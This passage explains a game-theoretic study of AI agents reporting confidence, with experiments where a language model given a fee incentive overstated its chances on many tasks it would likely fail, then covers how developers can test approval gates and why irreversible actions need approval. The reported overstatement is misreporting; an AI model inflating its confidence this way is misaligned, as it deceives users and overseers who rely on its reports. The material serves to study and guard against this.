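Arghal and colleagues prove that, with two rounds, consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that at least one side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the user expected only honest reports, she would blame a failure after a high report on bad luck. The agent could then gain by exaggerating, since this would not damage its reputation. How much it exaggerates depends on its reputation and on how much it values the present fee over the next one.

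They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success. Across 100 combinations of reputation and patience, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. It claimed the same on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so it seldom understated its chances. Poor calibration can't explain the exaggeration, because the model was told its true chance. Some of the exaggeration can't have been profitable, because in 36 of the combinations no report could have changed the agent's income. In at least 11 of those, the model still exaggerated on half or more of the tasks it would probably fail. In other cases it exaggerated less than the theory predicts, because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

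In a further test, the model answered real multiple-choice maths questions and estimated its chances of being right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points when the researchers asked directly, and by 19 points in the game. When it was at least 90% confident, 86.8% of its answers were right outside the game and 74.0% inside it. If a right answer gained 1 point and a wrong one lost 20, acting on those answers would lose an average of 1.8 points per answer outside the game and 4.5 inside it.

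The experiment shows that a model will exaggerate its confidence when it plays an agent with a financial reason to do so. It doesn't show that coding assistants do this with actual users, who are also harder to predict than the formula that stood in for the user here. But if an agent's reported confidence determines whether it gets the work, a developer shouldn't rely on that report alone. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reports would eliminate 68% of what the user could gain from delegating to an honest agent. Most of that loss would remain even if the user knew exactly how the model exaggerated, because she could no longer tell from a high report which tasks are easy.

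### Checking the gate against results

A developer can test whether a gate works by keeping the same kind of record used to correct the agent's confidence and adding the gate's decision on each proposed action. The record has to be collected under conditions that match those of the real work, because a correction based on the maths questions outside the game would have left the agent's confidence too high inside it.

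In the worked example, 40 actions would produce about six failures, compared with about two for an agent at break-even. By then the user would have lost 86 points. The record can be collected with smaller losses before the agent is allowed to act, by having it propose actions while a person does the work.

Missing results can make a gate look more accurate than it is. If 15 of 100 actions are wrong but only four mistakes have been found, measured accuracy is 96%, just above the required 95%. The developer can avoid this by investigating a random sample of actions instead of waiting for complaints. The developer also needs to review some of the blocked actions to learn how many were right.

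Confirming that an agent meets a high threshold also takes a lot of evidence. For a loss of 20, even an agent that never fails needs 62 successes before a developer can reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that its accuracy is at or below break-even. For a loss of 99, where break-even is 99% accuracy, it needs 299. Few developers will have that many comparable results for a rare and irreversible action, such as deleting a company's main database, so they have good reason to block it or require approval, whatever confidence the agent reports.
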